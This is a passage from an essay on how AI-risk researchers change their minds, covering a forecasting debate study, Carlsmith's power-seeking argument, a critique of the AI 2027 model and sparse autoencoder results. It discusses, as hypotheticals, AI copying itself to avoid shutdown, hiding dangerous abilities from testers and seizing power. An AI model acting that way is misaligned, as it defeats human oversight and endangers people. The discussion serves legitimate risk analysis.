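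Their example for value of information is Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her catastrophe forecast to 28% if that happened. Her possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%, so if it did not happen she would have to lower her forecast to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65 = 15.7%.

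The measure uses a logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for giving a high probability to whatever happens. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's expected improvement is:

- if AI does this: 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.0080
- if it does not: 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.0027

Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so the question gives her about 2% of the maximum possible value. That would make it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

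The value of discrimination is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once the answer is known. The researchers measure disagreement by adding what each person would expect to gain by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, this sum is (*p* − *q*) × log(odds of *p*/odds of *q*).

### Why the best question would close only 5% of the gap

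The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement score |
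|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%. The study combines their estimates into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.467, about 5% less than now. Measured in percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to 21.7.

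If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but Yael's worry would grow much more, so they would end up further apart. They would converge only if testers found nothing, because Yael would then become slightly less worried. The medians for the two groups follow much the same pattern. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1%.

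The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. And a question that closes in 2030 leaves 70 years in which things could still go well or badly.

Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. A sceptic may imagine a model that only just passes the test in a laboratory, while a concerned participant imagines one that defies a government. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be good news because it would show that testers were catching problems in time. One of them, Ume, would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system would be clever enough to hide its abilities and only a safe one would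 display them.

The 5% figure is for the median pair on one question. The same question would have removed 23% of the disagreement between another pair, Flint and Riley. The researchers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might change their views much more.

People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Several concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of new interest from policymakers, although the group had often said that particular policies would make little difference to them. Another question asked how they would respond to two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would have raised their risk estimate to 37%. When the group spent an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below where they had started.

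### Four explanations of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the disagreement might have lasted:

- The participants had not understood each other, or had not tried hard enough.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things in the longer run.
- They had different outlooks on matters well beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side gave its own best arguments and the other side's, and the two lists mostly matched. For example, both sides listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low risk. But participants could have listed the other side's arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics left out the first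 argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides thought the others had misunderstood them.

The two sides' different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of their disagreement. Some familiar subjects of debate did not matter to the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

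Longer-run expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that the last few tasks might be very hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy the most powerful systems.

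At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The two groups nearly agreed on the total probability of these outcomes.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
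| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. The groups agree here partly because the question is broader. They still gave very different probabilities that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, with medians of 12% and about 0.02%. They would probably also disagree about what to do now, since someone who expects the danger after 2200 can leave much of the work to later generations.

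The last explanation was that the two groups had different outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and predictions of upheaval tend to fail, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Each group believed the future the other expected would require a long chain of unlikely events. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas many sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

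Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. For the sceptics, the most informative question due to close by 2030 was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, would say their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic would not change theirs, which made this the question most likely to drive the two groups further apart.

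Changing your mind because people whose judgement you trust have changed theirs need not be deference, since they have probably seen something you would find convincing too. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may respond late to evidence that many of its members have already noticed. An outside critic might do better to persuade one respected insider than to address the whole group.

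### Who should have moved

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about which side the result reflected badly on. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with history and so had more to explain. Another agreed but did not think this helped the group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought such an argument was probably not good enough if smart people with good forecasting records heard it and still came nowhere near its conclusion. The same reader also thought safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

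The best reply is that superforecasters earned their records on short-range, mostly political questions, so those records may not be relevant. The 2025 results also count somewhat against the sceptics. People who assumed the world would change slowly should have become less confident in that assumption when AI progress exceeded their forecasts on all four measures. But most sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and faster progress does not show that such systems would want to kill anyone.

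Perhaps neither side should have moved much, since they began with different assumptions and most of the arguments they exchanged over two months had been in print for years. Karger and colleagues take a less flattering view of the earlier tournament. They think the lack of movement there would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon.

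An outsider who trusts both groups equally still has to decide how to combine their forecasts. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which the study used for its cruxes, gives 1.7%. A government might reasonably treat those as quite different risks, and the debate did not establish which is closer to the truth.

### Does this make debate useless?

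These results support Shlegeris's doubts, since even long and well-organised discussion left most people's views roughly unchanged. But the institute had chosen participants who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had also kept their low forecasts through the earlier tournament, so anyone easily persuaded by the usual arguments was probably no longer in the pool. With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants could noticeably change a group's median.

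Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more movement. In one survey, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These are self-reports, and the scientists often had new experimental results to discuss, while the forecasters mostly had only each other's reasoning.

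The study also measured changes in estimates of the chance of extinction, whereas a research group needs to know whether debate would change its work. Few of the participants were choosing an agenda. A researcher can learn from a critic that a project is hopeless without changing their estimate of the chance of extinction, and Kwa's conversation with Shlegeris about his project at MIRI had that kind of effect. A researcher might also keep the same agenda but run a different experiment after learning that sceptics would take a demonstration more seriously than another theoretical argument.

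Debate also showed participants where they disagreed. They spent much of their time discussing whether AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some saw it as proof that AI had become dangerously powerful and others as proof that people could control it, so two people could agree about future growth and still be no closer on the danger.

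The concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on all this, or about 2% of a working year. In the invented example about closed research, confidential criticism that took that share of a year was worthwhile if it had a better than 4% chance of exposing an unsound agenda. The forecasting studies did not try to measure that chance, but nothing in them suggests it is lower than 4%.

The conversations that MIRI began publishing in November 2021 are closer to the case of researchers choosing an agenda. Yudkowsky argued with Ngo about whether an AI system could do enough useful work to prevent a catastrophe without being dangerous itself. Ngo thought that systems might help a great deal, for example with alignment research, before they pursued large goals of their own. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to solve such hard problems would also be dangerous. He also argued with Christiano,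 who expected AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, with plenty of warning. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt change.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term event on which their theories clearly disagreed, but eventually settled on the Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Since AI did reach it, an observer who had thought the two equally reliable on this subject should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If AI had failed, the same observer would have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%. Even AI's success is weak evidence about their main dispute, because progress can be faster than expected and still be gradual.

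Neither Yudkowsky nor any of his main opponents came to accept the other side's overall view. In June 2022 Christiano published a long list of points on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately taking control from humanity, but disagreed about how much researchers could learn beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. They had known each other's views for years, so the published conversations may have contributed little to the list. But the list gave other researchers a narrower question to work on than whether Yudkowsky was right.

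## Critiques and results that changed researchers' conclusions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic's view barely changed after two months of argument. But some people who work on AI safety have changed their conclusions considerably, and a few have explained why. Some of them found the decisive point themselves, and others heard it from an outsider.

### Karnofsky and the missing experts

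When Holden Karnofsky first heard about the dangers of advanced AI in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's arguments, so he looked at who else accepted them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. By 2012 he thought he knew the main one, the distinction between AI "tools" and "agents" that he used in his critique of MIRI.

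Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, describes how this guess turned out to be wrong. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines much more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it.

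The book attracted much favourable attention, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make anything like his tool–agent argument. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 settled the matter for him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from the experts' silence. He went from doubting that Open Philanthropy should fund work on AI risk to advocating it.

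He had already heard most of the arguments he encountered in 2014. The new evidence was how experts reacted to them, which MIRI could not have supplied because he wanted to know what people outside MIRI knew. He had found public comments on his own organisation's work nearly useless, but here he learned a lot by seeking out particular people and asking them.

Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, also influenced him because it suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. So did improvements in how MIRI was run. He judged the effect of his changing social circle to be relatively minor, although he shared a house with a colleague who had close ties to the people he was coming to agree with. He described the change in his views as gradual and said that the new ones might be as flawed as the old. His case shows what changed an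 important funder's mind, but it doesn't show that his new views were more accurate.

### Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the case for AI risk easier to criticise by dividing it into parts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he set out six claims about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

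1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands what it would mean to gain power over people, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy (65%).
2. **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and use such systems (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
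4. **High-impact failures:** some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. **Disempowerment:** this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe:** that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these together gives about 5%. Open Philanthropy then commissioned reviews, most of which Carlsmith published with his replies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He later added more reviews. The company Good Judgment also collected forecasts from 21 superforecasters. The table gives some of the answers.

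| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
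| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Of the 12 reviewers' published estimates, seven were lower than Carlsmith's and five were higher. The highest, from Nate Soares of MIRI, was more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure. Thorstad thought powerful AI by 2070 was more likely than Carlsmith did, but he saw almost no chance that alignment would prove so difficult. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but much more optimistic about what would follow.

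Breaking the risk into steps also distorted some estimates. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have expected a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiplied to about 0.2%, a fifth of the figure they gave when asked directly. One explanation is the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people forget to assume that the earlier claims are true when they judge later ones, or hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Someone who gives 99% to each of ten certain steps ends up at 90%. But an argument with many doubtful steps is less likely to be true, and a reader cannot tell from the product alone whether a low estimate reflects real doubt or the fallacy.

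In the discussion under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith made progress on one step of the argument, how soon powerful AI might arrive. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone 80% sure that a trillion times more computing power would be enough to build it should be at least 40% sure that a million times more would be. Carlsmith had misread this as a stronger claim, and accepted something close to it after Kokotajlo drew some graphs. They found that Carlsmith put the chance of such systems by 2030 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Kokotajlo thought this left little to argue about, while Carlsmith said the difference could still affect decisions.

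In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, moving further from his reviewers, whose ten estimates by then had a median of 2%. His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. He had put 65% on the arrival of powerful AI, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only 5/65, or about 8%, once it had arrived. He imagined actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and expected that his fear would correspond to a risk above 8%. He concluded that if he could predict becoming more worried, he should already be more worried.

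A forecast can rise predictably even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and a tenth of waterfalls are deadly. The passengers' risk of death is 8%. If they pass the place where a sign would have ruled out a waterfall and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. But it should not jump to 50% unless they learn something else. Carlsmith suspected he had been preparing to make that sort of jump.

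Carlsmith's reasoning depends on trusting the fear he expects to feel in the future. A nervous flyer who expects to be terrified on a plane has no reason to think today that the plane is more likely to crash. Carlsmith acknowledged this and said that trusting his future fear was a judgement call, but he thought his future self would have more information about AI.

He could have done this check alone, since it used only numbers from his own report. Others had come close to the same point. He credited Kokotajlo with drawing his attention to some of these dynamics years earlier, and a forum reader had objected that a 5% estimate meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen. It is unclear how much either of them contributed to the revision.

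The superforecasters had less effect on Carlsmith, who said in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that he had shifted his view somewhat, but not heavily, towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their track records were mostly on shorter-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He still thought he should shift somewhat, because higher estimates from them would have made him more confident in his own view.

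### A physicist checks the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland later had their own work critiqued. In April 2025 they and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, none of the authors had 2027 as their median, but they considered it plausible and published a computer model in support.

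In June 2025, the anonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the forecast's code. The model predicts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Titotal, a computational physicist who has some familiarity with AI but claims no expertise in it, had first planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail.

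One version starts from the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. METR had found that time horizons were growing exponentially. The modellers started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months, and gave about 40% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

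Those doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on. Their total can't exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years, which takes about 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes if a working year is 2,000 hours. The next table shows how the time needed to reach that threshold depends on the 10% reduction per doubling, before the model adds any further acceleration from AI's help with research.

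| How much shorter each doubling is | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

The original model held this figure at exactly 10% in every simulation, although it varied many less important ones. The starting point hardly affects this curve. If AI systems in 2025 could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, the curve would still reach the ten-year threshold in 45 months, eight months later than with the original starting point. A Reddit user who made this change in the full simulation still got a median arrival date of 2035.

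titotal found other problems that anyone with the code could check:

- Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere in the same document that AI tools had sped it up by 3–30%.
- The group's preferred version described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The simulation never used that curve. The forecasters entered their own dates, which Lifland said the curve had informed.
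- A graph that the authors had shared as a picture of their prediction did not come from the model.

The critic, titotal, also made a mistake by writing that the authors had left the RE-Bench dates out of their write-up, but later found the dates in a table and apologised.

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, promised to correct the write-up and dropped one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the project paid titotal $500 and that the main correction would move the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The project did not accept that the model was bad and still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the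 AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data.

The forecasts then moved by more than nine months, in both directions. In April 2025, Lifland's median for AI about as good as top experts at nearly all intellectual work was 2031. It moved to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 by November, after early results from a new model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports earlier medians for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements. In the next update,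 also in 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

An outsider evidently helped here. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027*, some only in part, yet these errors got through. titotal could find them only because the authors had published their code. But the critique changed the model more than the authors' views, and within months the later dates given in 2025 no longer looked like a lasting victory for titotal.

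### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction because of its own experiments. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or an intention, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using. The team had invested heavily in this idea and in 2024 released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use.

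In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the model's original activations.

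The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples well. One with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which matter most for safety. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap. In a separate paper, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Two of the DeepMind researchers were co-authors, so that paper was not fully independent.

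The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. Researchers need examples of a concept to train a linear probe for it, but an autoencoder may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The experiment did not test this possible advantage. In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, putting less effort into completely reverse-engineering models and more into problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. Researchers at Anthropic, who had also worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, continued to develop related tools.

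The team changed its mind without outside persuasion, but it needed a rival method for comparison. An experiment that tested only whether the features looked meaningful could have kept giving encouraging results for years. It also helped that the team's members could drop a favourite tool and still work on interpretability.

### What had MIRI predicted?

Sometimes the two sides of a debate cannot agree on whether a striking result counts as evidence. In 2023 critics of MIRI argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values should make MIRI more optimistic about alignment. Yudkowsky had written for years about how hard it is to tell a machine what people want. In his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her out. GPT-4 would easily identify what is wrong with that outcome.

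MIRI's defenders replied that the critics had misunderstood the argument. The defenders said they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay saying that it had never been about whether a machine could understand what people want.

One critic accepted this but thought it left out a third task, between understanding values and caring about them. That task is to produce a usable procedure for telling good outcomes from bad. The critic argued that MIRI had treated this as hard too, citing a 2017 talk by Soares and how much MIRI had said about the complexity of human values. According to the critic, people can now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. The answer is in plain words, so nobody has to search the model's internal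 workings for its idea of goodness.

There were two main replies. The first was that MIRI had worried about extreme cases, such as which future a superintelligence should build, rather than the familiar ones GPT-4 handles well. An AI with almost all human values, but no dislike of boredom, might repeat one perfect experience forever. The critic thought this changed the question, since hardly any human could describe the ideal future either, and an AI with ordinary common sense would not rush into anything irreversible. The second reply was that a more powerful AI searching for whatever GPT-4 would approve of might find something bizarre that GPT-4 approved of by mistake.

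How much MIRI should have changed its view after GPT-4 depends on what it had claimed. Suppose someone gave MIRI's view a 50% chance of being right, and GPT-4's performance was 20% likely if the view was right and 80% likely if it was wrong. The chance that MIRI was right then falls to 20%. If MIRI's claim was only about whether an AI would care about human values, GPT-4's performance was equally likely either way, and the chance stays at 50%. Nobody had written down such numbers beforehand, so people argued about how to interpret old essays.

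The critic seems to have been right on the narrow point that anyone who had expected it to be hard to get a machine to judge everyday outcomes as well as a person should have become more optimistic about that part of the problem. But the critic agreed that GPT-4's answers did not show that it cared about human values, and MIRI had come to see getting a machine to care about them as nearly the whole problem. The outsiders in this debate were well informed and had read the old texts closely, but that was not enough to resolve the disagreement.

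### Changes of mind in other sciences

Psychologists have tested more systematically how scientists respond to evidence. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues asked research psychologists how strong they thought various effects were, before and after the release of results from four large projects that repeated earlier experiments.

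The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayes' rule required of anyone who trusted the new results. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that people became more critical of a replication when it threatened what they already believed, or that those with a personal stake in an effect updated their beliefs less. People who scored higher on intellectual humility updated slightly more. These results are more encouraging than those of the forecasting studies, but the psychologists had an easier task because each replication measured exactly what they had estimated.

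A 2025 test of two theories of consciousness was harder to interpret. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a large part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly interconnected a network is, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers, known as the Cogitate Consortium, to design the experiment. They registered in advance what each theory predicted and how they would interpret the possible results.

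The consortium showed clearly visible images to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was shown, but the consortium did not find this. Some of each theory's other predictions succeeded.

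Neither side gave up its theory, and supporters of both found reasons in the experiment's design or measurements to discount the failures. The dispute did not become any friendlier either. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Agreeing on predictions in advance made it harder to deny that some had failed, but nobody had to say how many failures would be enough to reject a theory. Each theory also has many parts that its supporters can adjust, much as Lakatos described.

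### When criticism worked

Criticism that changed researchers' conclusions was usually about something narrow enough to check. titotal pointed to particular lines of code, and Carlsmith found two inconsistent numbers in his own report. The DeepMind team found that one method detected harmful requests better than another. Karnofsky's question was broader, but he had a definite expectation about how experts would receive a book, and they received it differently. In the argument about GPT-4, by contrast, the two sides first had to agree on what MIRI had claimed.

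The people who found the problems also knew the work in detail, though they didn't always know the field. titotal, for example, was not an AI expert but could read a simulation. That kind of skill is much more common than deep knowledge of alignment, so a group may have more useful critics than it thinks, at least for the parts of its work that outsiders can inspect.

It probably helped that the people concerned could concede a point without giving up much else. AI 2027 could move a date by nine months and still hold that superintelligence might arrive soon. A supporter of a theory of consciousness, by contrast, may have decades of work at stake. McDiarmid and colleagues found that personal investment made no detectable difference among the psychologists they studied, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But those psychologists were revising the size of an effect, which is different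 from abandoning the theory one is known for.

In none of these examples did a group drop its whole agenda because a critic showed that its basic assumptions were wrong. The DeepMind team came closest, but it relied on its own experiments. Open Philanthropy's advisers made a more fundamental criticism of MIRI's research in 2016, but it had little effect on MIRI's direction.

These cases also don't show how often criticism succeeds, because people are much more likely to write about changing their minds than about reading a critique and carrying on. Suppose that 5 out of 100 serious critiques change a group's plans, and that groups write up 80% of those but only 2% of the rest. Readers will see about four successes and two failures, and may conclude that criticism works two-thirds of the time when the true rate is 5%. McDiarmid and colleagues avoided this problem by recording beliefs before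 anyone knew the results, so they also counted the people who didn't change their minds.

Critiques that changed a researcher's mind can also be missing from the public record. A researcher who drops a weak project after a conversation over lunch has little reason to publish anything about it. Shlegeris's conversation with Thomas Kwa about Kwa's project at MIRI is public only because Kwa and his teammates described their experience, and nobody knows how many similar conversations have gone unrecorded.

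## What outside scrutiny adds and how it can be arranged

The best argument for outside scrutiny starts from the problem that people who know an agenda well enough to criticise it usually share its basic assumptions, and so may seldom overturn them.

### Organised scepticism and invisible assumptions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Scientists should share their findings openly, judge a claim by the method behind it instead of the authority of the person making it, and not bend results to suit their own interests. They should also practise organised scepticism, in which the community tests claims before relying on them. Individual scientists can then be vain or stubborn without doing much harm, because other people check their work. Similarly, a group does not have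 to notice that it is overconfident in its agenda if people elsewhere test its claims.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that scrutiny works only if the people doing it have different background assumptions. Evidence supports a theory only in combination with such assumptions, and a community cannot see the ones that all its members share. One of her examples was the chipped stones left by early humans. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution saw hunting tools. Others, who assumed that women's gathering was at least as important, saw tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, so finding more of them would not have exposed the hunting assumption while nearly everyone in the field shared it.

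An example with invented numbers illustrates what this implies for choosing reviewers. Suppose that 60% of an agenda's serious flaws are ordinary ones, each of which a competent insider has a 50% chance of noticing. The other 40% are hidden from insiders because they depend on an assumption that all insiders share. Four insiders working separately will catch about 56% of all the flaws, and a fifth will add about two percentage points. An outsider who misses every ordinary flaw but notices 15% of the hidden ones will add six points. If there are no hidden flaws, this outsider will add nothing.

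Longino listed four conditions that a community must meet if criticism is to improve its beliefs:

- It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, where critics get roughly as much respect as people presenting new results.
- Its members respond, so that over time their beliefs change because of the criticism.
- Critics and defenders share some standards, so that criticism can be relevant to what the community is trying to do.
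- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that a view does not prevail because of its supporters' power or because nobody let the other side speak.

She later softened the last condition because some people know more than others. The conditions don't require a group to answer every comment, so they are compatible with Karnofsky's experience that strangers seldom taught him anything. But a group that publishes everything and never changes its mind fails the second condition.

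### How insular is AI safety?

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnographic study of how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together. They also looked at its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites Ahmed among scholars who think these ties have made the field ideologically uniform and kept other people out. An ethnography can show how a community comes to agree, but it can't measure how much more uniform it is than another field.

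In their 2025 paper *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller analysed co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. By comparison, if people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one field if the fields were the same size, and 68% would if one were four times as large as the other. The concentration of links in so few papers may matter more than the overall split, because a few people changing jobs could cut most of the connections.

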